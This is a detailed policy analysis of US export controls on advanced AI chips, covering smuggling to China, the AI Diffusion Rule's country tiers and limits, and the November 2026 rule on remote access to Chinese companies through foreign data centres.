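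The Megaspeed case can be used to argue both for and against requiring licences for more countries. The US government investigated the company for about two years before blacklisting it, and a licence requirement could have held up its orders during that time. But according to Tom's Hardware, the New York Times found that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after June 2025. Nvidia says the Commerce Department had given permission. If Nvidia is right, the department that was investigating Megaspeed also let the sales proceed, and a licence requirement might have changed nothing.

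Smugglers can also move to countries the rule does not cover. In September 2026 Taiwan indicted nine people over illegal exports of Nvidia's B300 chips to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. Exporters still do not need a licence solely because a shipment is going to Taiwan. A country-by-country rule cannot close every such route without becoming worldwide. Supporters can reply that the rule does not need to be worldwide, because smugglers who move from a more lenient country to one like Taiwan risk prosecution there.

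BIS may also lack the staff and budget to run a wider system. Grunewald and Fist put its 2024 export-enforcement budget at $55 million and estimated that smugglers made $140 million in profit from three reported deals. One BIS officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Gregory Allen argued in his *Written Testimony* to a House committee that China is betting on its smugglers to find the gaps in BIS enforcement.

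Congress could answer this objection by giving BIS more money. The White House requested $313 million for the agency for fiscal year 2026, up from $191 million, and Grunewald and Fist estimate that a fine in one large smuggling case could exceed its annual budget. Licensing also shifts some of the work to exporters, who must gather the information before they apply. The Department of Justice says that the Commerce Department has raised export-control penalties eighteen-fold compared with the Biden administration, but it gives no totals, and higher fines do not increase the number of inspectors in Malaysia.

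A licence requirement for exports to Malaysia applies to sellers in California as much as to those in Singapore, which weakens the argument that BIS should focus on domestic sellers first because the Super Micro and Earthmade cases both involve Californian companies. The argument is stronger for sellers who were already breaking the law and hiding it, because catching them takes investigators and informants regardless of which countries are covered.

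It may be better to check buyers more carefully. Grunewald and Fist take smuggling very seriously, but none of their six recommendations is a licence requirement for more countries. They note that Nvidia has 80 to 95 per cent of the market, so a few companies could do most of the checking. Those companies have little reason to check thoroughly, because criminal penalties apply only to wilful violations. Grunewald and Fist would require owners to notify BIS when more than 100 controlled computers change hands or location within three months, reward whistleblowers, and use the chips themselves to verify that they are not in China. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes that the government certify chip distributors and require them to use approved shipping companies.

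Supporters of licensing can reply that BIS could make these checks a condition of each licence. Under the November 2026 rule, BIS already expects exporters to keep records of how a foreign data centre vets its customers, according to National Law Review. But a notification rule would collect much of the same information without making every buyer wait for permission. The evidence of smuggling is good enough to justify making sellers identify their buyers in Singapore and Malaysia, but it gives little support to requiring licences for sales to Switzerland.

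The diversion argument is harder to defend now that Washington allows sales of advanced chips to China. Between December 2025 and May 2026 the Trump administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, according to licensing data that Head Topics attributes to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. That is almost twice Epoch AI's median estimate of the number smuggled in 2024 and 2025 combined. The approved chips may not all have been delivered, and the H200, which China may now buy under licence, is not Nvidia's best chip. Epoch AI thinks that roughly half the chips smuggled in 2025 were of newer types. Tighter controls on Malaysia could therefore still protect an American lead in the best chips, but they can hardly be justified as part of a policy of keeping all advanced chips out of China.

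### Very large data centres abroad

The argument about offshore data centres would apply even if no chips were smuggled. It depends on three assumptions: that leading AI models will keep needing enormous data centres, that companies will build some of them outside the United States, and that the location affects who controls them. A foreign government could demand a share of the computing power or seize the machines, and American inspectors could enter only with its consent. On this view, the US government has the most influence before the chips leave, when it can refuse a licence or attach security conditions.

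Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, warned that undemocratic countries with money, available energy and flexible regulation wanted to build the largest kind of data centre, and could overtake the United States in compute if it did not insist on safeguards. The Gulf is the main example. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced AI partnerships with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The UAE partnership includes plans for a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. The Saudi partnership includes more than $80 billion of cross-border AI investment. In July 2025 the governments were still working out the details, including the security measures.

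The UAE's planned imports for one year are larger than Epoch AI's median estimate of the number of chips smuggled to China over two years. Lawful sales therefore deserve at least as much attention as smuggling from anyone concerned with where the world's compute ends up. But exporters had needed licences for both the UAE and Saudi Arabia since 2023, so the Gulf deals show what the US government can do with an existing requirement, not that more countries need to be covered. To make the case for wider controls, supporters need to name other countries that could host data centres on this scale and to which chips can still be exported without a licence.

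Refusing licences also doesn't address the reasons companies build abroad. Egan notes that American companies struggle to get enough electricity and permits at home. If Washington blocked their foreign projects without fixing that, some of the capacity might never be built, and whether that is good or bad depends on how fast one wants AI to develop.

Egan thinks that supplying American chips abroad, with safeguards, would extend American influence. She would keep the most advanced training in the United States and its closest allies, and supply other partners with less powerful systems. Countries that build on American hardware would have less reason to buy Chinese technology, and the United States would have more say over how they use AI. She fears that restricting exports too much would alienate allies and encourage them to find other suppliers. She notes that China has committed nearly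 $100 billion to its chip industry through a state fund.

That danger depends on China having good chips to sell. In 2025 Grunewald and Fist estimated that the best American chip was two to three times as fast for AI training as the best Chinese one. Of the 22 notable models that Chinese developers had built entirely in China and whose hardware was known, only two used Chinese chips. Chinese companies also pay smugglers for chips, so China probably has few good ones to export, although that could change within the lifetime of a data centre. The two views could also be combined if BIS required a licence but granted it readily, which would spread American chips while keeping a record of where they went.

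### A licence as something to trade

A licence requirement gives Washington bargaining power if the buyer badly wants the chips, cannot get equivalents elsewhere, and believes its application might be refused. Nvidia's market share makes the first two conditions plausible for now. In the Gulf deals, for example, both governments wanted chips that their companies could not import without American permission. The withdrawn draft of March 2026 would have applied the same method to the largest orders worldwide.

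Singapore is a more recent example. The day after BIS announced the November 2026 rule, the prime minister offered to help American officials check how companies there use their chips, and the two governments agreed to discuss Singapore's continued access to the chips, according to Head Topics. The timing suggests that the licence requirement had an effect, but its size is unclear because Singapore had already helped inspect Megaspeed seventeen months earlier, when no licence was needed.

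Using licences as bargaining power conflicts with the usual defence of wide licensing, that BIS will approve nearly everything. A foreign government has little reason to make concessions for a licence it is practically certain to get. But if Washington refuses often enough to make the threat credible, honest buyers face a real risk of being denied chips. Officials who want foreign investment also have a reason to overlook a rich country's poor security if it offers more than a careful country can. Egan reports that even close allies have begun to call for AI computing that does not depend on the United States, so a threat that works this year may leave Washington with less bargaining power later.

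### Anthropic's case for wide controls and Nvidia's against

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, supported wide controls in a submission to the White House in March 2025. It proposed that countries with a high risk of smuggling should sign an agreement with the US government before hosting more than 50,000 American chips. The agreement would commit them to aligning their export controls with US controls and preventing smuggling to China. Anthropic also suggested lowering the AI Diffusion Rule's licence-free allowance of 1,700 H100s and giving BIS more money. It also asked for 50 gigawatts of new power for AI data centres in the United States by 2027.

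Anthropic competes with foreign AI companies and needs enormous amounts of compute, so it would benefit commercially from a rule that slowed its rivals and left more chips for American buyers. That is a reason to check its claims against other evidence. Its concern about small orders is fairly well founded, since a smuggler can split purchases among several companies, but estimates of smuggling are too uncertain to show how large the allowance for such orders should be.

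Nvidia, which makes its money selling the chips, opposed the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025. It called the rule "misguided" and argued that worldwide controls would weaken American competitiveness without improving security, partly because they would cover technology already available in ordinary gaming computers. When Anthropic defended the rule again that spring, Nvidia accused it of telling "tall tales" about smuggling. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said for years that there was no evidence of chip smuggling to China, according to Head Topics.

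That claim now looks hard to defend. By October 2026, Nvidia was calling smuggling "a losing proposition" and saying its work with law enforcement had led to prosecutions, in a statement reported by NDTV Profit. Its commercial argument is stronger, because customers who cannot rely on American chips have a reason to finance a competitor. This argument is strongest for countries with little sign of smuggling, where a licence requirement would put sales at risk and prevent little diversion.

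## The AI Diffusion Rule: worldwide licences in three tiers

The Biden administration made the fullest attempt to control AI chips worldwide in its last days. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, appeared in the Federal Register on 15 January 2025. Exporters would have needed permission to send an H100 to any country, including Canada and Britain, unless the sale fitted one of several broad exceptions. The rule took legal effect on 13 January, but exporters had until 15 May to comply. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

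### Who was in each tier

The top tier was the United States and the 18 countries already listed, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan. The bottom tier was Macau and the countries under arms embargoes, where BIS kept its existing strict rules. The middle tier was every other country, including India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland, Brazil and Singapore.

BIS gave two criteria for the top tier. A country's government had to have measures against diversion, and local companies had to be likely to use advanced AI in ways that served the security interests of the United States and its allies. CSIS had inferred from the list of countries that enforcement was an unofficial criterion, but it was one of BIS's stated criteria. BIS did not explain which criterion Poland or Switzerland had failed.

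A company in the top tier could buy as many chips as it liked without applying for a licence, if its ultimate parent was also from the top tier. It had to sign a certificate promising not to resell the chips outside the tier. It also had to promise not to rent outsiders enough computing power to train a model above the rule's limit of 10²⁶ operations. A German data centre could therefore, for most purposes, have served customers in Austria, which was outside the tier, but it could not have let them train a model above that limit.

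### The limits, converted into H100s

BIS set its numerical limits in aggregate TPP. Dividing each by 15,830, the TPP of one H100, gives these figures:

| What the limit applied to | Aggregate TPP | H100s (about) |
|---|---|---|
| Small-order shipment that the exporter had to report in advance | 3.2 million | 200 |
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Top-tier buyer whose certificate the exporter had to send to BIS | 253 million | 16,000 |
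| Licensed chips in one middle-tier country, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same, if the country's government gave security assurances | up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| Nationally approved operator in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| The same operator, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| The same operator, end of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 |
| The same operator, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

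The results are so close to round numbers that BIS probably started from counts of H100s. Newer, more powerful chips would have used up the limits faster.

The exception for small orders was open to buyers everywhere outside the bottom tier. The exporter had to sell directly to the buyer, not through a distributor, and send BIS a statement from the buyer that it was within its yearly limit. BIS defined the buyer as the ultimate parent company, so a business group could not multiply its allowance by ordering through subsidiaries, but a smuggler could still have done so through shell companies by hiding who owned them.

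Exporters would have needed a licence for larger orders in the middle tier. BIS would have presumed approval until it had licensed about 50,000 H100s for the country, and then refused further applications. Every middle-tier country had the same allocation, so India, with more than 1.4 billion people, could have received no more chips under these licences than Luxembourg. A government could have up to doubled its country's allocation by promising the United States that it would protect the chips. BIS listed no governments that had done so when it published the rule.

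Two more exceptions were meant to spare ordinary trade. Private companies outside the bottom tier could receive chips for design, manufacturing or storage, but not for training models. BIS also extended an existing exception, for chips not designed or marketed for data centres, to every country outside the bottom tier. Gaming chips therefore generally would not have needed an individual licence, which weakens Nvidia's complaint that the rule would restrict technology found in gaming computers.

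### Approved data-centre operators

No middle-tier country could have built a very large data centre under its ordinary allocation. The campus later planned for Abu Dhabi is part of a deal for 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, ten times the number of H100s BIS would have licensed for the whole country over three years. BIS offered to approve the operators of projects on that scale in advance.

A company from the top tier could apply to become a universal validated end user. One approval would then have covered its data centres in every country outside the bottom tier. BIS would have let it install at most 25 per cent of its total AI computing power outside the top tier, and at most 7 per cent in any one country in that group. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. An American operator with a million H100s could have placed up to 250,000 outside the top tier, with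 no more than 70,000 of them in India, for example, and would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States.

Companies from middle-tier countries could apply to become national validated end users. They needed a separate approval for each country, and their limit in each one rose from 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to 320,000 in 2027. BIS intended these limits to keep each operator about a year behind the largest clusters used for training. Several approved operators could work in the same country, and their chips did not count towards its allocation for ordinary licences, which stayed at 50,000. BIS hoped that the low allocation would push large buyers to seek approval and accept its security conditions.

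BIS's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* sets out those conditions. An operator needed a credible plan for physical, cyber and personnel security, or a record of providing it. It could not have ties, including joint research agreements, to military or intelligence users as US export rules define them. It also had to stop depending on advanced chips and certain network equipment made by companies from Macau or the arms-embargoed countries.

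Approved operators had to send BIS an inventory of their chips twice a year and let it review their records on site. National operators also had to list their customers and explain how they could verify that the chips had not left the country. BIS suggested measuring how long a signal takes to travel between the data centre and a secure server nearby. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick enough reply proves that the chips are within a certain distance of the server.

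### The control on model weights

The rule also covered model weights, the parameters of a trained model. Exporters would have needed a licence to send an unpublished model's weights abroad if training it had taken at least 10²⁶ operations, about eight times as many as the 200-billion-parameter model in the earlier example needed. At full speed, 1,700 H100s would take almost two years to perform that many operations, and 50,000 would take 23 days. A country that put its whole allocation into one cluster could therefore have trained a model above the limit, although developers were planning much larger ones.

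BIS was stricter about model weights than about chips because a thief can copy weights and send them anywhere at once. It would have presumed denial of licences for companies from outside the top tier. Top-tier companies could keep weights in any country outside the bottom tier if they met BIS's security requirements. A new foreign direct product rule extended the control to models trained abroad on American chips.

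BIS exempted published model weights and the unpublished weights of any model less capable than the best published one. The control would therefore have loosened as open models improved, whoever released them. It also placed no new restriction on using a model over the internet. A Brazilian company could have paid to use the most advanced American model, but could not normally have received a copy of its weights.

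### A university and a cloud company in Switzerland

Suppose a Swiss university orders 500 H100s directly from an American supplier. The chips' aggregate TPP is 7.9 million, well within the small-order limit, so the supplier needs no licence but must notify BIS before shipping because the order exceeds 3.2 million TPP. If the university orders through a local reseller instead, the exception does not apply and the order needs a licence.

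Suppose a Swiss cloud company orders 20,000 H100s, with an aggregate TPP of 317 million. The exporter has to apply for a licence and attach the purchase order. BIS is inclined to approve it if Switzerland has enough of its allocation left. If nobody else has used any of the allocation, the order leaves room for about 30,000 more H100s. A year later the company wants another 35,000. BIS refuses unless the Swiss government has negotiated a larger allocation.

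The company could instead become a national validated end user, which would allow it up to 120,000 H100s in Switzerland in early 2026. It would then have to meet the security conditions and give BIS a list of its customers. It would need a second approval to open a data centre in Austria.

### Why BIS wanted a worldwide rule

BIS had designed its earlier controls to keep even small numbers of chips from hostile armed forces and intelligence services. The Diffusion Rule covered large numbers of chips going everywhere else. BIS argued that the next generation of models would make it much easier to build chemical or biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks and spy on whole populations. Training such a model took thousands of advanced chips, and any export of chips or weights, even to an ally, added some risk that they would be stolen or resold. A worldwide licence requirement would let officials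 examine risky sales and see where the chips went.

BIS wanted to allow some chip exports because it thought that American developers might need to build large clusters abroad to stay ahead, and that foreign companies would find uses for AI that American ones would miss. It published three years of limits in advance so that companies could plan.

BIS gave thin evidence for requiring licences worldwide. It cited press reports that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. But exporters had needed a licence to sell to such subsidiaries anywhere since 2023, so those reports were mainly evidence that BIS was struggling to enforce an existing rule. A worldwide requirement might have exposed buyers who concealed their Chinese owners, but that does not explain the caps on middle-tier countries.

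### Objections to the rule

Nvidia and AMD argued that the limits could push countries towards Chinese technology, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. A quick switch was unlikely, because China was short of good chips. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that the rule signalled to 120 nations that they "couldn't necessarily count on us" for AI. His point about reliability is harder to answer. BIS had set no limits beyond 2027, so a company planning a data centre in Warsaw could not have known how many chips it could add in 2028.

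The Trump administration had similar complaints. Jenner & Block report that BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic". In its original cost estimate, BIS had expected only about 800 extra submissions and about half an hour of work per licence application. The estimate leaves out the much larger cost of securing a data centre and checking its customers.

The rule's text supports the charge of complexity. One section opens the small-order exception to buyers in every country outside the bottom tier. Another lists the exceptions that exporters may use for countries in groups D:1 and D:4, which include Saudi Arabia and Vietnam, but omits the small-order exception. Read literally, the rule might have denied a Vietnamese university an exception that BIS had described as available to it.

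Supporters of the rule, such as Anthropic, could answer that the complicated parts applied mostly to companies buying thousands of chips, which can afford lawyers. A simpler rule would probably have been harsher, since much of the complexity came from exceptions. But BIS could have applied the same limits to fewer countries, and it never showed that the middle tier had to be so large.

### Abandoned but still on the books

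On 13 May 2025, the Commerce Department announced it was rescinding the rule. BIS said the rule would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies and damaged diplomatic relations, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). None of these reasons concerned whether the rule would have reduced smuggling. The European Commission welcomed the decision. The public comment period was still open, and the Federal Register (2025) lists 67 comments.

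The announcement did not repeal the rule. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains that Jeffery Kessler, the head of BIS, told his enforcement staff to ignore the rule until the agency had formally withdrawn it. BIS also warned companies that using advanced Chinese chips, such as Huawei's Ascend series, could violate US export rules.

Because exporters never had to comply, shipment data cannot show whether the rule would have worked. The smuggling that continued in 2025 is not evidence that the tiers failed, and no one can name a country that turned to Chinese suppliers because of the caps. Some buyers may have rushed to order before 15 May, but that would show only that they expected the rule to apply to them.

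The cloud company Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 GPUs. If they were as powerful as H100s, and the rule had applied throughout, they would have exceeded the combined allocations of Singapore and Malaysia. Megaspeed would have needed approval as an operator, and BIS would have received its customer list, though BIS might still have approved it.

In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, for its opinion on whether BIS had followed the law, according to Pillsbury (2026). The Congressional Review Act requires an agency to send a new rule to both houses of Congress and to the head of GAO before the rule can take effect. On 12 May 2026, a year after the announcement, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded that the press release was such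 a rule. GAO reasoned that the decision not to enforce applied to exporters generally, governed their future conduct and carried out agency policy, and that none of the Act's exceptions covered it.

Pillsbury therefore concluded that the AI Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect and that BIS had not validly excused anyone from complying. However, GAO cannot force an agency to enforce its rules, and BIS did not start enforcing this one. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, an online copy of the regulations, still contained the conditions for approved operators on 26 August 2026.

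Leaving the rule in place also created doubt about controls that the Trump administration wanted to keep. Before 2025, a separate provision required a licence to ship top-category chips such as the H100 to a Chinese company's subsidiary in a country like Malaysia. The January 2025 rule removed those chips from that provision because its new worldwide requirement would cover them. Once BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, an exporter could have argued that no enforced rule covered the shipment. BIS rejected that reading in its guidance of 31 May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring.

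BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in the November 2026 rule on remote access, noting that it "has never been enforced", as The Vanguard USA reports. For the eighteen months between the press release and the rescission, the regulations still required exporters to have a licence for every country in the world, though the government had told them to disregard that requirement.

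## The 2026 rules: a withdrawn worldwide draft and the rule now in force

When the Trump administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it promised a replacement. In March 2026 the press reported on a draft that would again have covered every country, but the government withdrew it within days. According to Morgan Lewis, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on 14 July that the administration no longer planned to replace the Diffusion Rule and would work on other rules. Four months later BIS issued the rule now in force. It adds five countries to the list of those to which exports need a licence, and also covers data centres anywhere abroad that serve Chinese companies on a large scale.

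### The draft of March 2026

News organisations reported on 5 March 2026 that the US government was considering a rule requiring exporters to get its approval before sending AI chips to any country. The conditions would have depended on the size of the order, with one band for up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, another for 200,000 or more, and a third in between. For the largest orders, the buyer's government would have had to reach an agreement with Washington that included investment in the United States.

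*BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) puts the TPP of Nvidia's B300 GPU, used in GB300 systems, at about 54,000, so each B300 counts as roughly 3.4 H100s. The lowest band reached about 3,400 H100s, twice the yearly small-order allowance under the Diffusion Rule. The highest began at about 680,000 H100s, more than twice what a nationally approved operator could have installed in one country by 2027. The draft seems to have been looser than the Diffusion Rule on quantities but stricter on close allies. Under the Diffusion Rule, a German company could have bought any number of chips without applying for a licence, while the draft would have required approval for exports to Germany too.

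The government never published the draft, so press reports are the only source for its contents. Outsiders cannot check how it defined an order, or whether it would have combined several purchases by the same buyer. If it had not, a company could have avoided the top band quite easily by splitting its order. Officials also circulate drafts with ideas they later drop, so the reports show only that the administration considered worldwide licensing. The government withdrew the draft on 13 March, eight days after the first reports.

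### Easier sales to China

Two months before the draft became public, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved some chips for China, such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, to case-by-case review. To get that review, exporters must meet certain conditions, including one on factory capacity that could otherwise produce equally or more advanced chips. The limit of 21,000 TPP is just above the MI325X's 20,919 and far below the B200's roughly 36,000 and the B300's roughly 54,000.

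BIS eased the policy only for chips exported from the United States to China or Macau. According to the Federal Register (2026), BIS kept the presumption of denial for chips sent to China from other countries and for Chinese companies' operations abroad.

An administration can ease chip sales to China and require licences for more sales elsewhere without contradicting itself, if it wants to keep only the best chips out of China. BIS would then let Chinese companies buy H200s under supervision, and would require licences for sales to Malaysia to stop B300s from being diverted to China. BIS also gets a better record of the permitted sales if the chips are exported directly from the United States.

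But older chips can partly replace newer ones if a buyer gets enough of them. If all the nearly 900,000 chips approved for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026 were H200s, their combined TPP would equal that of about 264,000 B300s. A cluster of older chips uses more electricity and needs more networking, so the two are not equivalent in practice. Still, DeepSeek trained its R1 model on H800s, which exchange data between chips more slowly than H200s do.

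The November rule makes H200 sales to Chinese companies harder to defend, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says the rule is meant to undermine those companies' ability to train advanced models on American chips. The two policies are consistent only if "advanced" means better than any model an H200 cluster can produce, and BIS has not said that it does.

BIS reviews licences for Malaysia and the other four newly listed countries case by case, according to National Law Review. Because of the overlap, a Malaysian university and a Shanghai technology company that each want H200s face the same kind of review on paper, though the criteria differ. The university is much more likely to get a B300.

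### How the November rule came about

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the new rule on 15 November 2026 and published it in the Federal Register on 19 November, when it took effect. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the rule's text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which advises the president, although BIS normally writes the chip controls itself. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets the wording as a sign that parts of the government disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

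The new rule uses "SI", for Super Intelligence, in place of the "AI" used in earlier rules. BIS explains in a footnote that it is following Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. The new term doesn't affect which products need a licence. An "SI semiconductor" is an ordinary AI chip, whether or not the buyer is building superintelligence.

BIS removed the Diffusion Rule's country tiers and its control on model weights but, as Morrison Foerster point out, kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. A B300 made in Taiwan and installed in Germany therefore stays under US export law, even though exporters ordinarily need no licence for Germany. Without that reach, BIS could hardly apply the new controls to how German data centres use such chips.

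### Data centres that serve Chinese companies

Under the rule's end-user test, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will give companies from Macau or the arms-embargoed countries access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. The rule applies to data centres in any foreign country, and its main targets are outside China. The summary line of *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) wrongly places the data centres themselves in arms-embargoed nations.

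BIS did not convert the threshold into numbers of chips, but National Law Review did:

| Chip | TPP (about) | Number needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

Nvidia sells the B300 in GB300 racks of 72, so three racks fall just below the threshold and four exceed it. At full speed, 758 H100s would train the 200-billion-parameter model from the earlier example in about six months. Small businesses and many research projects can therefore stay below the threshold, while a customer that could train a fairly large model or run one for many users would exceed it.

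WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low, since the Diffusion Rule let an exporter send a buyer more than twice as much each year without a licence. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Diffusion Rule's allowance applied to a buyer's whole order, while the new threshold counts only the computing power available to restricted companies. A data centre with 100,000 H100s can stay below it if its Chinese customers have access to only 700. But the threshold is low by BIS's earlier standard. In May 2025 BIS advised exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts at most, so the 95 servers needed to cross the new threshold draw only about one megawatt.

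An operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a Chinese customer's work across several buildings. BIS adds up the computing power in "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads as a single system, whether they are next door or connected only by software. Unrelated operators are a harder case. Suppose a Chinese company rents 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated cloud companies. It has 7,000 chips, but no single operator has supplied more than 12 million TPP. Training one model across all ten would be slow and might link the sites, but the company could easily run a separate copy of a finished model at each one, which would not obviously link them.

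National Law Review notes a larger gap: the rule does not apply to a Chinese company that rents chips in the United States, because those chips have not been exported. This is less worrying in that American police and courts have more power over a data centre there than over one in Malaysia. But if the aim is to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models, the location of the chips makes little difference.

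The new control applies to operators as well as exporters. A German company could install 2,000 B300s for European customers without a licence. If a Chinese games company later rented 300 of them, with an aggregate TPP of 16.2 million, the German company would need a licence, even though the chips had not moved. It would not need one if the Chinese company rented only 200, with an aggregate TPP of 10.8 million. American operators are not exempt from this control, even in countries where they can buy chips without a licence.

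After the November rule, a Chinese company that wants to use 1,000 H200s faces very different treatment depending on where it gets them:

| How the company gets the computing power | How BIS treats it |
|---|---|
| Buys the chips and imports them from the United States into China | Case-by-case review, if the exporter meets the January conditions |
| Buys the chips and imports them into China from another country | Presumption of denial |
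| Buys the chips for its own data centre in Malaysia | Presumption of denial |
| Rents the chips from a much larger Malaysian cloud company | Case-by-case review |
| Rents the chips in the United States | No export licence, since no chip leaves the country |

The company therefore has a better chance of getting the chips in Shanghai than in its own building near Kuala Lumpur. That is strange if BIS is mainly worried about the Chinese army, which can use machines in China more easily and secretly than machines abroad. BIS may want to keep Chinese cloud companies from expanding abroad with American hardware, or it may find direct exports easier to count.

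### The exception for recommender systems

The exemption for commercial recommender systems applies only if the restricted companies use the computing power for nothing else and the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. BIS says it exempts these systems because they do not pose the same threat to national security.

That may be true of the software, but the chips are general-purpose. A video company could rank clips on 1,000 H100s during the day and train a language model on them at night. It would lose the exemption, but neither the chip supplier nor BIS could easily detect the training from outside. The data centre's operator might notice a change in network traffic or power use if it were looking. The exemption spares online shops and social networks from needing a licence, but it makes the control harder to enforce.

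### Licences for five more countries

Exporters now need a licence to send these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) puts the total number of countries covered in this way at about 45. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries.

When BIS considers an application for one of the five, it weighs the effect on US security and foreign policy, the country's own export controls, and how well its government cooperates with BIS on enforcement. A company in Kuala Lumpur can therefore lose a sale because of weaknesses in Malaysian customs that it cannot fix. This partly suits Washington, because it gives the company a reason to press its government for better enforcement. Shortly before BIS released the rule, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their GPU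 imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

BIS also threatens governments that tolerate evasion. It could restrict imports from their countries, downgrade their status under US export rules, or put local companies on the Entity List. Governments outside the five therefore also have some reason to cooperate, though they might reasonably want to know what BIS counts as tolerating evasion.

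For American-owned buyers in the five countries, monthly reports from the supplier replace the licence. Each report must list the parties and their parent companies, the final destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. BIS will learn almost as much from these reports as it would from a licence application, but only after the chips have moved. It could have offered the same arrangement to a well-run Singaporean company but did not, which suggests that it either values American ownership for its own sake or doubts that it could punish a foreign owner as effectively.

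### What changed for the United Arab Emirates

Law firms have described the UAE's position differently. Holland & Knight list it among the destinations with a new licence requirement, while Legal 500 says the November rule preserves the treatment the UAE received in July. The older documents support Legal 500's account. Exporters have needed a licence for the UAE since November 2023, and BIS's July rule in the Federal Register (2026) expressly maintained that requirement while exempting approved buyers.

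The confusion probably comes from how BIS wrote the rules. BIS originally controlled chips for the UAE because the country was in group D:4. The UAE's move to group A:5 in July would have ended the licence requirement for AI chips if BIS had not provided for the UAE separately. In November BIS rewrote the section that lists the licence requirements, and someone who read only the new text could mistake the UAE's separate entry for an addition.

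BIS has approved three kinds of recipients in the UAE, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026):

- Government agencies can receive the chips, including the armed forces but not state-owned companies.
- The Emirati AI company G42 and its cloud business Core42 have approval for 270 days, until about April 2027. After that they must become "U.S. companies" or apply to remain approved.
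- Eight American companies and their subsidiaries are approved: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI.

Exporters need a licence to supply anyone else, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of approval. Approved companies remain subject to the new data-centre control. For example, Microsoft would need a licence to give Chinese companies access to 300 B300s at a data centre in Abu Dhabi.

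### Whether BIS has the legal power

The Export Control Reform Act lets BIS regulate the movement of goods, software and technology. In 2009 and 2014 BIS advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the customer receives none of these. WilmerHale argues that BIS now appears to regulate the service as well as the chips, and doubts whether the law allows every part of the rule.

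One of the critics' better arguments comes from BIS's earlier support for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to let the government control foreign adversaries' use of technology through the cloud. Congress described the bill as an expansion of BIS's powers, and it had not become law when BIS issued the rule. Critics can ask why BIS wanted the bill if it already had the power. But agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm a power they think they have, so BIS's support does not settle the matter. The bill lapses when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and supporters would then have to reintroduce it.

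BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". Shipping AI chips to a Chinese company already required a licence, and renting the same chips abroad gives the company much the same computing power. That is a good reason to want the control, but it doesn't show that Congress authorised it.

BIS has a better legal defence for its control on new sales. It requires a licence to ship the chip, which is plainly an export, and asks what the seller knows about how the chip will be used. BIS has long restricted exports this way, for example when American equipment is bound for a factory that makes advanced chips. The control on new shipments therefore probably has a fairly sound legal basis.

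Chips already installed are a harder case. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as an in-country transfer, even if the hardware stays in the same rack under the same owner. BIS has some basis for this, because the EAR define an in-country transfer to include a change of end use. But if renting out a chip was not a transfer in 2014, BIS needs to explain why renting it to a different customer is one now.

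BIS also claims that a 2023 control already covered some rentals. That control requires a licence for chips shipped "for an entity" headquartered in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. In the preamble to the new rule, quoted by Holland & Knight, BIS says the phrase always covered a data centre where such a company was the exclusive or primary remote user, meaning it used more than half the computing power.

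This older control depends on the share of a data centre's capacity that a Chinese company uses, while the new threshold is a fixed amount of computing power, 12 million TPP. A small data centre that rents 400 of its 600 H100s to a Chinese company is well below the threshold, but the older control applies because the company uses two thirds of the capacity. A data centre that rents 5,000 of its 100,000 H100s to the same company is far above the threshold, though the company uses only 5 per cent of the capacity.

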